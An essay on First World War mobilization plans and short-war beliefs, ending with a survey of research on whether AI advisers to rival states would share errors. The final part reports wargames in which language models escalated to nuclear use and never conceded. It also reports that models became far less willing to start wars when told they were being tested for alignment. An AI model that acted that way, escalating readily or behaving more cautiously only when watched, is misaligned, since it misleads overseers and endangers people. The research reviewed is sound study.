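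Russia's rules made it easy for a foreign attaché to mistake preparations for mobilization. In March 1913 the tsar approved regulations for an official "period preparatory to war", which the government could declare before mobilization and during which the army could begin preparing. The ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable, and the cabinet and the tsar then had to approve the declaration.

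Van Evera's estimate covers only how late the true reports arrived. A government that expects to lose by waiting may also respond to a mobilization that has not happened, and faster but less reliable intelligence does not remove that danger.

### What a two-day lead was worth

A simple model shows how much the value of a lead depends on the strength of the defence. Suppose two equal armies each mobilize at a steady rate over twelve days, and one starts two days before the other. Lanchester's square law gives the largest defensive advantage the leading side could overcome on each day.

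| Days since the first army began | First army's strength | Second army's strength | Ratio | The first army wins if each defender is worth fewer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33% | 17% | 2 to 1 | 4 attackers |
| 6 | 50% | 33% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 attackers |
| 8 | 67% | 50% | 1.3 to 1 | 1.8 attackers |
| 12 | 100% | 83% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 attackers |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 attacker |

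If defenders fight no better than attackers, the first army can wait until day 12, attack with its full strength and win with about 55% of its men left. A two-day lead would then decide the war, and the most alarmed statements of July 1914 would have been sensible.

If each defender is worth two attackers, the opportunity ends after about seven days, when the first army is little more than half mobilized. If each is worth four, it ends on day 4. Most of a real army's units were still at home or on trains that early, so the same two-day lead would have been nearly useless for a general attack.

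The model fits Van Evera's view that leaders cared so much about small leads because they overrated the attack. It leaves out much, including places where a small force could do lasting damage by arriving early.

### Liège

Liège was a Belgian fortress town with a vital railway junction. Schlieffen had meant to march round it through the Netherlands, but Moltke feared a British blockade and wanted the Dutch to stay neutral as a "windpipe" for German trade. His right wing therefore had to pass through Belgium alone, and it needed the tunnels and bridges at Liège intact. He wrote before the war that his troops could take the town only "if the attack is made at once", before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts.

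A precaution against a long war thus left less time for diplomacy. The German plan required peacetime army units to attack Belgium and Luxembourg immediately after mobilization was ordered, long before it was complete. Other powers could, at least in principle, mobilize and then wait behind their frontiers, but Germany had no plan for doing so.

The staff kept the attack on Liège secret from Bethmann Hollweg, and possibly from the Kaiser. The chancellor understood that Germany would have to strike quickly if Russia mobilized, but he could not judge how much time he had to negotiate without knowing that the plan depended on surprising a neutral fortress.

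Sagan had good reason to treat Liège as a real opportunity for the attacker. Surprise mattered there, and once Moltke had chosen his route he had to hurry. He also had a reason for the route, since he estimated on 5 August 1914 that attacking France directly from German territory would have taken three months and given Russia far too much time. All of this followed from the decision to seek a quick victory over France. The elder Moltke's plan to defend in the west would have required neither Liège nor an attack in the first days.

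### Options that nobody had prepared

Trumpener explains that the eastern deployment plan Moltke dropped in April 1913 had allowed for a war in which France stayed neutral at first. The German foreign office had told Moltke that France might do so, but he doubted it. He expected France and Russia to mobilize at the same time and wrote that neither would be a "disengaged spectator".

This was a reasonable forecast given the Franco-Russian alliance, and it did not depend on any theory about attack and defence. Some historians have taken the cancellation as proof that Moltke had already decided to attack in 1914 or 1915, but Trumpener notes that their evidence is entirely circumstantial. Even so, the forecast was a poor basis for keeping only one plan, because if it was wrong, Germany would have to invade a country that might have stayed out of the war.

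Russia had two versions of its 1912 schedule, and both sent armies against Germany. The first sent four armies against Austria-Hungary and two against Germany, and the second moved one of those four to the German front. When the government wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, its generals said they had no plan for it. General Anton Denikin later called the idea "pure improvisation". Yanushkevich warned Sazonov that once a partial mobilization had begun, a general one "could not be put into operation".

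Changing a deployment was difficult even for a staff that had prepared for it, as Austria-Hungary found. Conrad's planners had divided the army into three groups to keep it flexible. Of its 48½ infantry divisions, at least 28 would go against Russia or Italy and eight would guard the Balkan frontier. The remaining dozen or so, known as B-Group, could go against either Serbia or Russia.

In the last days of July, B-Group went south to fight Serbia. When Russia intervened, B-Group was needed in Galicia, but the railways had to carry the main force there first, and B-Group arrived too late to affect the early battles. Kronenbitter blames political considerations above all, since Conrad wanted to keep the troops against Serbia for as long as possible. But Kronenbitter thinks rigid railway schedules contributed too.

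Some changes to the plans may have been difficult rather than impossible, though, and officers had reasons to blur the difference. Van Evera cites historians who think Russian officers exaggerated the problems of partial mobilization and German officers exaggerated those of turning their army east. He suspects the Russian staff left partial mobilization unprepared in part because ministers might have used it. He infers this from the officers' other opinions, since little direct evidence of their reasons survives.

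The belief in attack also made a muddled mobilization seem more dangerous. An army that spent a week untangling its trains might lose some ground and then hold if defence was strong, but it could lose the war if attack was strong. When the Russian generals told Sazonov that a partial mobilization would be extremely dangerous, they were combining a fact about railways with a judgment about German striking power. As a foreign minister with little military knowledge, he could not easily tell the fact from the judgment.

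They also had a political reason to mobilize against both enemies. Bethmann Hollweg had told the German parliament in 1912 that Germany would fight if a third party attacked Austria-Hungary. Mobilizing only in the south would have left Russia's northern frontier exposed to a German attack. Van Evera accepts that some of this reasoning was correct, given what German leaders believed. He also thinks critics have overstated how far Russia's inflexible plans caused the war, because Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before anyone in Berlin knew about the general one.

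## Expectations of a short war and the fighting of 1914

Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, finds that military leaders in all the main countries knew a war might drag on, and that they planned fast campaigns because they dreaded that outcome. He rejects the view that Europe's military leaders shared the short-war assumption, which is the belief or hope that a war between great powers would be over in weeks or months. That view became standard among historians in the 1970s and 1980s, together with the idea of a cult of the offensive. A war plan that has to succeed within six weeks seems to support it, because it looks like the work of people who expect a short war.

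### Who expected what in Germany

Confident predictions of a short war are easy to find. Van Evera quotes Bethmann Hollweg, who expected a "brief storm", and the Kaiser, who told departing troops that they would be home "before the leaves have fallen from the trees". One of the Kaiser's generals expected to beat France in two weeks, then defeat Russia and restore order in the Balkans. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks.

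Some of this is weak evidence, since a ruler sending men off to fight is unlikely to give them his best estimate. The military historian John Kuehn (2014) also argues in *The Great War: Myths about Myths* that the Kaiser was talking only about France, and that the general staff wanted a quick victory there so that Germany could survive a long war with Russia. The general's plan to tour the Balkans is harder to dismiss.

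Schlieffen seems to have believed in a short war. Stein describes him as convinced that Germany could beat France within a few weeks. He also had a strong reason to want this to be true. According to The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014), he and his followers thought Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined its enemies. The obvious alternative was to wear the enemy down by avoiding battle, as Frederick the Great had done in the eighteenth century, but that had lengthened Frederick's war and ruined Prussia's economy.

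Others were much gloomier. The elder Moltke warned the German parliament in 1890 that the next war might last seven years, or even thirty. Colmar von der Goltz had written in 1883 that a future war would require the whole people, and both he and Wilhelm von Blume, another leading military writer, expected it to be long. The younger Moltke doubted from the start that victory would be quick, and Stein thinks he eventually became convinced that the war would be long whatever happened to his plan.

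Moltke acted on these doubts. He kept the Netherlands neutral as a route for imports, protected the iron ore fields of Lorraine, and put an army corps in East Prussia to slow the Russians. Seligmann considers these precautions sensible but points out that they made a quick victory even harder. From late 1912 Moltke also demanded a much larger army, partly because he expected a war of attrition.

Moltke also tried to build up long-term stocks, but the Prussian War Ministry stopped him. Its officials assumed that a modern economy was so sensitive to disruption that whichever side lost the opening campaign would give up, in which case the stocks would have been a waste of money. Bloch also thought modern economies were fragile, but he expected armies to fight on regardless. Germany therefore went to war with supplies for a short war, even though its chief of staff expected a long one.

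### Planning for a short war without believing in one

Seligmann suggests that Moltke kept a plan he did not expect to work because it was probably the best one he had, and Schlieffen might have been right. Even if the plan failed, Germany would hold Belgium and northern France, which contained some of the richest industrial and mining districts in western Europe.

This reasoning is easier to follow with some numbers. Suppose a planner values a quick victory at 1 and total defeat at 0. Let *p* be the chance that an opening attack wins the war quickly. Let *a* be the value of the long war that follows if the attack fails, and *d* the value of a long war in which his army defends from the beginning. He does best to plan an attack when

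*p* + (1 − *p*)*a* > *d*, or *p* > (*d* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

The table sets *a* at 0.05, so a failed attack leads to something close to total defeat.

| How the planner sees a long defensive war | Value of *d* | Lowest chance of quick victory that justifies attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As bad as a failed attack | 0.05 | Any chance at all |
| Very bad | 0.2 | 16% |
| Tolerable | 0.5 | 47% |

In the first two cases, a planner who gives the attack one chance in five of success should still attack, and would produce the same plan and timetables as an optimist who gives it nine in ten. A fast war plan alone therefore does not show whether its author expected a short war or could not face a long one. Seizing the enemy's mines and factories raises *a*, which makes attacking reasonable at even lower odds.

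Like the elder Moltke, the planner who defends in the third case thinks better of defence than the other planners do. He is no more pessimistic about attacking. The younger Moltke could therefore have been right about how long the war would last and still have chosen the wrong plan, because he underrated what Germany could achieve by defending in the west.

The calculation also assumes that there will be a war. Someone who thinks a quick victory unlikely and a long war ruinous has a strong reason to keep the peace. For Morgan-Owen, the main puzzle for historians is now how leaders could choose war while knowing what it might be like.

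One answer, from the historian Stig Förster, whom Morgan-Owen cites, is that the German officers' high social standing depended on their claim that they could deliver victories. Admitting that they probably could not win would have undermined that standing. Moltke also thought that war was coming anyway and that Germany's chances were getting worse. In December 1912 he wanted war "the sooner, the better".

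### France, Russia and Britain

In 1912 the French deputy Émile Driant announced, as confidently as any German, that the first great battle would decide the war. The expectations of French commanders are less clear. Foch preached decisive battle, but he also taught that wars since Napoleon had absorbed all of a nation's resources, which suggests a long struggle. Morgan-Owen argues that Joffre did not mean to win the war with his opening attacks. He meant them to hold German troops in the west while Russia invaded East Prussia, and eventually to help persuade Germany to negotiate.

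This reading makes sense of France's alliance, but it fits rather badly with Joffre's statement that he meant to attack with all his forces. He told so few people his intentions that nobody can be very sure what they were.

The Russian planners wanted a quick success against Austria-Hungary and to prevent a quick German success against France. They thought both Russia and Germany could sustain a long war. Alekseev, who favoured attacking Austria-Hungary, wrote that Germany would find a protracted struggle in the east "both dangerous and disadvantageous".

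The three Entente powers often hoped their allies would decide the war. British observers admired Russia's military reforms and expected its army to do much of the fighting. Some people in France and Russia thought the British navy could end the war within four months by cutting off German trade.

British naval officers were generally less optimistic about a short war. Sir Charles Ottley, a former director of naval intelligence, wrote in 1908 that sea power would grind the German population down "slowly perhaps". He thought this would work, but other admirals were less certain. Kuehn, drawing on the historian Nicholas Lambert, says the British hoped to win quickly through economic warfare, but Morgan-Owen thinks few expected sea power to act that fast.

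Britain also had the most to fear from a short war, because such a war would most likely end in France's defeat. Lord Kitchener, who became war secretary in August 1914, predicted at least three years of fighting. He began raising armies that could not be ready until well into 1915, and met remarkably little political opposition. In mid-August, Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, ordered warships that would enter service in mid-1915 at the earliest.

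These decisions show what ministers expected once they were at war. They are weaker evidence of what ministers had expected in July, when the cabinet was still deciding whether to fight.

### Lieber's challenge and what survives it

In *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, the political scientist Lieber (2007) used the newer research to argue against the idea that Germany blundered into war. He argued that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe, knowing that the fighting would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view, they had no bold plan for quick victory, did not misjudge modern warfare, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first.

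Lieber was arguing against defensive realism, the theory that states mainly want security and often fight because each side's precautions frighten the other. Much of that theory grew out of studying 1914. If Lieber is right, Van Evera and Snyder lose their best example of dangerous military beliefs.

Lieber relied heavily on Förster, who had used the rediscovered German planning papers. *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), a reader's notes on Lieber's article, sets out the main findings:

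- The elder Moltke saw that other countries now had good railways too. Prussia had lost the advantage in deployment that it enjoyed in 1870, and nobody was likely to repeat such a rapid victory.
- Schlieffen's war games never produced a dependable way to crush France.
- Senior officers wrote in internal papers that if they did not win quickly, the war would turn into prolonged battles of attrition.
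- Some of the officers who best understood this danger also argued hardest for war.

It is still uncertain how widely German officers shared these views. Seligmann reports that Förster found that almost the entire military hierarchy except Schlieffen expected a long war. Stein agrees that Moltke expected a long war but finds that Schlieffen's pupils and the War Ministry widely expected a short one. The ministry's refusal to stockpile supports Stein, because officials who privately expected years of fighting would have had little reason to block Moltke.

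Lieber's conclusion that the Germans did not misjudge modern warfare also goes further than this evidence supports. An officer can know that years of attrition will follow if an attack fails and still badly overestimate its chance of success. The claim that there was no blueprint draws on Zuber's thesis, which most specialists reject.

Snyder replied in the summer of 2008, in an exchange with Lieber published in the journal's correspondence pages as *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). Snyder had earlier found that doubts dropped out of successive drafts of Schlieffen's plan, which suggests how officers could be both well informed and mistaken. This can't be the whole explanation, because Förster's evidence shows that Moltke still had doubts in 1914. But Moltke changed only parts of the plan in response to his doubts, and he kept the opening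 attack on France.

The staffs did not all expect a short war, so their plans for quick campaigns were largely similar policies rather than evidence of a shared mistaken belief. One of the main claims of the shared-error reading is therefore wrong. The claim that the staffs shared a belief in attacking is much better supported, because even officers who disagreed about the length of the war held that belief.

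Pessimism doesn't make the leaders look better either. Jervis (2017) observes in his introduction to *New Light on 1914?* that people tend to blame a government more if it knew it was heading for a catastrophe.

### The campaigns of 1914

The armies tested their beliefs within weeks. The losses below are rounded, include prisoners and missing men, and are disputed in several cases.

| Campaign | Who attacked | Approximate losses | Result |
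| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battles of the Frontiers, August | France in Lorraine and the Ardennes; Germany through Belgium | France over 200,000; German losses lower | French attacks failed; Germans advanced deep into France |
| Tannenberg, East Prussia, late August | Russia, then Germany | Russia over 100,000, mostly prisoners; Germany 12,000 | Germans destroyed a Russian army |
| Galicia, August–September | Austria-Hungary and Russia | Austria-Hungary 300,000–400,000; Russia 200,000–250,000 | Austro-Hungarian army retreated to the Carpathians |
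| The Marne, September | France and Britain counter-attacked | Disputed; some estimates reach 250,000 on each side | Germans retreated and dug in |
| First Ypres, October–November | Mainly Germany | Germany 130,000; Britain 58,000; France at least 50,000 | German attack failed |

Most of the great offensives had failed disastrously by mid-September. Förster (1999), in *Dreams and Nightmares*, writes that all of them had, but the Russian attack in Galicia captured the city of Lemberg and drove the enemy back more than a hundred kilometres.

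The rival general staffs were badly wrong to expect that infantry could, as a general rule, win fire superiority and then storm a position. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone, many of them in the Ardennes, where units advanced with poor reconnaissance and little artillery support. The Germans also failed when they attacked Russian infantry at Gumbinnen in East Prussia on 20 August.

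Attacks could still work with the right equipment. The first infantry assaults at Liège were costly and took none of the main forts, but German troops got between them into the town. The last fort fell on 16 August, after heavy howitzers had arrived. The Japanese had needed such guns at Port Arthur ten years earlier. Philpott and Boff (2019), in *Transforming War, 1914–1918*, write that most armies were still arguing about industrial warfare when the war began. Their doctrine was therefore less fixed than the word "cult" suggests.

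An attacker could avoid the enemy's front by going round it. The Germans found an open flank in August because the French had put most of their strength further south. By late November there were no open flanks left, and the two sides' trenches stretched about 700 kilometres from Switzerland to the North Sea. A staff officer could have predicted this from the troop density at Mukden.

Armies had more room to manoeuvre in the east. The Germans won at Tannenberg by moving troops along their own railways and attacking the flanks of a Russian army that was too far from its neighbour to get help. Kuehn notes that the strength of defence explains less about the eastern front, where distance and quarrels between allies also prevented a decisive result. The armies were therefore most wrong about attacking in the west, where the staffs had most wanted a quick result.

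The general staffs believed that a few days' lead in mobilizing would decide the war. The fighting barely tested this belief between France and Germany, because both ordered mobilization on the same afternoon and neither had a lead. Germany did set itself a deadline, the forty days of Schlieffen's plan. Its armies began to retreat from the Marne on day 39, counting from 2 August, the first day of mobilization.

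Stein attributes the failure there to poor communications, too few divisions and exhausted troops. The German right wing had been marching for a month, while Joffre brought men from Lorraine by train to form a new army near Paris. Bernhardi had expected large defending armies to shift their reserves slowly, but railways made these movements much faster inside France than he had expected.

Two Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August, sooner than the Germans expected and before Russia had finished mobilizing. The invasion ended in disaster at Tannenberg, but it alarmed Moltke enough that he took two corps from his right wing in the west and sent them east. They arrived too late for Tannenberg and were absent from the Marne. Danilov's risky attack may therefore have done for France roughly what he wanted, though in a way few people had planned.

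The Prussian War Ministry was badly wrong to expect that the side that lost the first campaign would give up. France lost hundreds of thousands of men and many of its mines and factories, and kept fighting. So did Russia after Tannenberg and Austria-Hungary after Galicia. Foch and the other believers in morale were partly right, because the French army retreated for two weeks after terrible losses and then counter-attacked. Courage helped its soldiers keep fighting after defeat, although it could not carry them through rifle and shell fire.

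Planners expected existing stocks to last. France had about 1,300 shells for each of its 75-millimetre guns, enough for less than an hour and a half of firing at the top rate of fifteen rounds a minute. Planned production was about 12,000 shells a day for some 4,000 guns, or three per gun. On 20 September 1914 Millerand, again war minister, met industrialists in Bordeaux to ask for far more.

Other armies also ran short of shells. By November the British were rationing shells for their field guns and the Germans at Ypres were running low, and the Russians were short by the end of the year. Observers had reported ammunition shortages in Manchuria, so the armies had some warning. The shortages also affected countries whose leaders had expected a long war. In Germany, Moltke had forecast one, but the ministry had refused him the stocks he asked for.

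### How one side's error hid the other's

Van Evera thinks Germany's advance close to Paris in early September made its plan look better than it was. He calls the Schlieffen Plan a disastrous scheme that came near success only because the French plan "was equally foolish". He argues that if the French had defended instead of attacking into Alsace-Lorraine, they would have smashed the German army at the frontier.

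The possible combinations make the point clearer. Only the one in the top left happened.

| | France attacks in Lorraine and the Ardennes | France defends and reinforces the north |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Germany attacks through Belgium** | Deep German advance, then retreat from the Marne | Probably a much earlier German failure |
| **Germany defends in the west** | Probably a costly French failure | Probably little movement |

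Van Evera is too confident about the top-right outcome. Joffre underestimated how far west the German right wing would reach, partly because he did not expect the Germans to use reserve divisions in the front line. A French army defending the common frontier would have been in the wrong place. It needed to hold the Belgian border in strength, roughly as General Michel had proposed. Even so, the troops and shells that France used up in Lorraine and the Ardennes would have been very useful further north.

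German mistakes also made the French plan look less bad than it was. After the French attack in Lorraine collapsed, the German armies there attacked in turn and failed to break through near Nancy. The French could hold them with fewer men, so Joffre was able to send troops to Paris. If the Germans had stayed on the defensive in Lorraine, they could have spared men for the right wing.

When both armies overrate attacking, one can still gain ground if its enemy makes worse mistakes, so its gains are weak evidence of how well either side understood war. Some of the German gains in late August came about because French infantry attacked German rifles and guns, which was evidence for the strength of defence. A German officer following the advance on a map could nonetheless reasonably have concluded that attacks worked.

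Germany's near-success also encouraged people to blame the execution of its war plan. Wilhelm Groener, who ran the general staff's railway department in 1914, spent much of his time after the war explaining why Germany had lost. Engelsberg Ideas' *The forgotten lessons of First World War strategy* reports his conclusion that the army would have won quickly if it had followed Schlieffen's ideas. Groener could make that case because the Germans had got so close to Paris. It would have been much harder if a well-placed French defence had stopped them in Belgium.

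## Whether AI advisers to rival states would share errors

In August 1914 it was hard for a German officer to see his own army's mistake, because the French were making it too. Officials in rival states who consult AI advisers could end up in a similar position. Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers to factual questions, and the way companies build them resembles the way the general staffs came to think alike. The models differ much more in simulated crises, although they share some leanings.

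### How models come to resemble one another

Officers in several armies learned from the same few books and battles. Similarly, companies train language models on text, much of it from the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) lists this overlap first among possible reasons why models from three companies made similar forecasting errors. A mistake common in that text could end up in every company's models, even if no company had looked at another's work.

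Companies also train models on answers written by other models (distillation). This passes on habits along with knowledge, as adopting a rival's field manual would. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, faced this problem when they built TypewriterLM, a model meant to know nothing later than 1913. Other teams had built similar historical models from old books, then used answers from modern models to teach them to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues argue that this brings back modern language and behaviour even if nobody includes a modern fact, so they took every answer in their own instruction training from historical documents.

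Similar training methods could also make models alike without any copying, much as officers' professional interests made armies alike. Most commercial models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Spiro suggests that this may push different models towards the same standard of helpfulness and the same ways of expressing confidence.

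Developers also copy one another's designs. TypewriterLM follows the design of Meta's Llama 3 but was trained on very different text. Models with the same design can reach different conclusions, just as French and Russian planners could use Prussian staff methods and still choose to defend.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much each route contributes, because companies disclose little about their training.

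### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the company HuggingFace and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. They left out questions that both got right because any two good models will agree on many of those.

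| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low standard because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so comparing some pairs of models with other pairs is more informative. On the HuggingFace questions, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than an otherwise similar pair, and two with the same underlying design agreed about 8 points more often.

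More accurate models also erred more alike, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the study's regression predicts that a typical pair's errors will agree about 60% of the time, rising to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two points. Two governments that each bought the best model available might therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

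Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. The questions that good models still miss are also likely to be unusually misleading.

A model's name is a poor guide to how independent it is of other models. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

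These percentages, which Kim and colleagues measured, are rates of error agreement, the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not the correlation *r* that measures correlated misjudgment, because they don't show how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes error agreement from joint failure, the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is.

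Suppose two advisers are each wrong one time in five. In cases where at least one is wrong, both are wrong 11% of the time if their errors are independent, and 52% of the time if the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.6. This share matters more for rival states, because it determines how often one side would see what the other had missed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

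Models also share errors when they have no list of options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme questions. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Repeated answers from one model scattered randomly around its usual answer, so averaging them would remove the scatter but not the error shared with other models.

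Forecasting is closer to what a general staff does. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical for human forecasters.

The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every question a 30% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached 30% through different reasoning. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common mistake.

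### Why quiz results may not carry over

An error that AI models appear to share may have little to do with their knowledge, because test formats can also create patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. This finding doesn't overturn the results of Kim and colleagues, who asked whether different models choose the same wrong answer.

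In a crisis, there is no known correct answer to check advice against, and rival governments would ask different questions. Their AI advisers could therefore give different recommendations that rested on the same mistake, such as overestimating the advantage of attacking.

Past crises make poor tests because the models' training data includes how those crises ended. A model that advises caution in a July 1914 scenario may be drawing on accounts of the war that followed. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) raises the same difficulty about the 1930s and instead examines a crisis that began after the models' training had ended.

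Models with no knowledge of the First World War would also avoid this problem. TypewriterLM learned from about 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from 1700 to 1913. GPT-1914, a smaller model that appears in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), learned from books published between 1880 and 1914.

These models are still too weak to stand in for a staff officer. In a test of recall, the better version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for only 6.2% of events before its cutoff. Its training text was all in English and came almost entirely from Harvard's library, so the model couldn't show whether German and French reading led to the same conclusions. Luo and colleagues tested its recall, reasoning and ability to follow instructions, but not its military judgment.

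### Nuclear crises with models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Both sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

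In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

In other respects the three models behaved very differently.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
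| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Length of the game against itself | 7 turns | 40 turns | 9 turns |

GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario set a deadline. On a scale where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its typical peak rose from 175 to 900. Claude's stayed at around 850 with or without a deadline. Payne suspects that training from human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but only until defeat looked certain. He can't be sure that the deadline itself was responsible, because the games with deadlines also had different stories.

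The games that models played against themselves come closest to rival states with the same adviser. Claude's game ended in a knockout within seven turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Sharing an adviser therefore didn't always lead to the same result. But each model played itself only once, and each in a different scenario, so the contrast may be explained equally well by the scenarios or the models.

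In every one of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, models argued for preventive action, a clear parallel with 1914. However, the scenario had suggested the idea. In one game, Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The result shows that models readily use this argument when someone supplies it, but not that they are inclined to make it unprompted.

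### What makes models more willing to use force

Other researchers have varied one fact at a time, which makes it easier to see which facts change a model's answers. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to invade another country from 0 to 100. He used five invented scenarios and every combination of seven facts, and collected 64,000 answers.

High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and foreign condemnation each lowered it by 10 points or less. A closing window of opportunity had a statistically significant effect in only two of the five scenarios, so a tendency to move first is much less evident here than in Payne's games. Domestic support and the chance of victory also mattered most in four other models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to invade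 when victory was likely. Average willingness ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer models from 13 groups of developers. Chupilkin varied five facts and collected 12,800 answers. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. He then added "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the start of the prompt. Willingness to start a war fell in every model, and the average dropped from 21 to 7. The number of civilian victims now had the largest effect on 12 of the models.

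Many models share this pattern, which makes safety tests harder to interpret. A government that tested its adviser openly might greatly overestimate how cautious the adviser would be in use. A rival government with a different model could make the same mistake.

The models in these experiments mostly agree on what should decide whether to go to war. But Chupilkin's prompts told them whether the chance of success was high or low, while the general staffs of 1914 had to estimate it themselves. His results suggest that an error in such a forecast would influence most models in the same direction, but they don't show whether the models would make the same error if they produced the forecast.

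### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested four American and four Chinese models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, using 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The models recommended a course of action instead of playing a leader through a whole game. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and gave each model every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons.

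The models differed most over escalation. The share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed by more than chance would explain. Only 10 pairs differed over arms control, and none differed over whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, which all eight models almost always advised against.

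Two models can share an error even if this test finds that they differ. If the same scenarios make both more likely to recommend force, but one always goes a little further, the test will count them as different. The results for individual countries suggest that this happens. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The average rate was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States.

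Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may reflect real strategy, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Either way, rival states that consulted the same model in the same situation could get different advice.

All the models recommended actually using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of escalation responses, far less aggressive than their behaviour in Payne's games. The results aren't directly comparable, because Payne's models had to win a contest over many turns against an opponent who was also escalating, while these models answered a single question.

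### How much the prompt changes

Some of the models' apparent leaning towards force comes from how people use them. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a wargame by Rivera and colleagues, who had found that all five of their models escalated. One model played all eight invented countries, choosing from 27 actions on each of 14 days. Elbaum and Panter used a small model with little safety training from the French company Mistral, and ran each version of the game ten times.

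| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Prompt asks the model to weigh its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lowest setting for randomness in the answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt asks the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Each addition was under 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800 words. Two governments using the same model could therefore get quite different advice if their staffs wrote different instructions. But none of the additions eliminated escalation entirely, and the study covers only one model.

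In the nuclear benchmark, wording mattered less than the country. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models. DeepSeek's rose most, by about 8 percentage points. Language may matter more. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts, which may have made the American and Chinese models look more alike than they would be when used in Washington and Beijing.

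### From advice to decision

The public evidence of governments using such advisers is mostly about the United States. Elbaum and Panter reported in 2025 that the American government was already using language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists several contracts:

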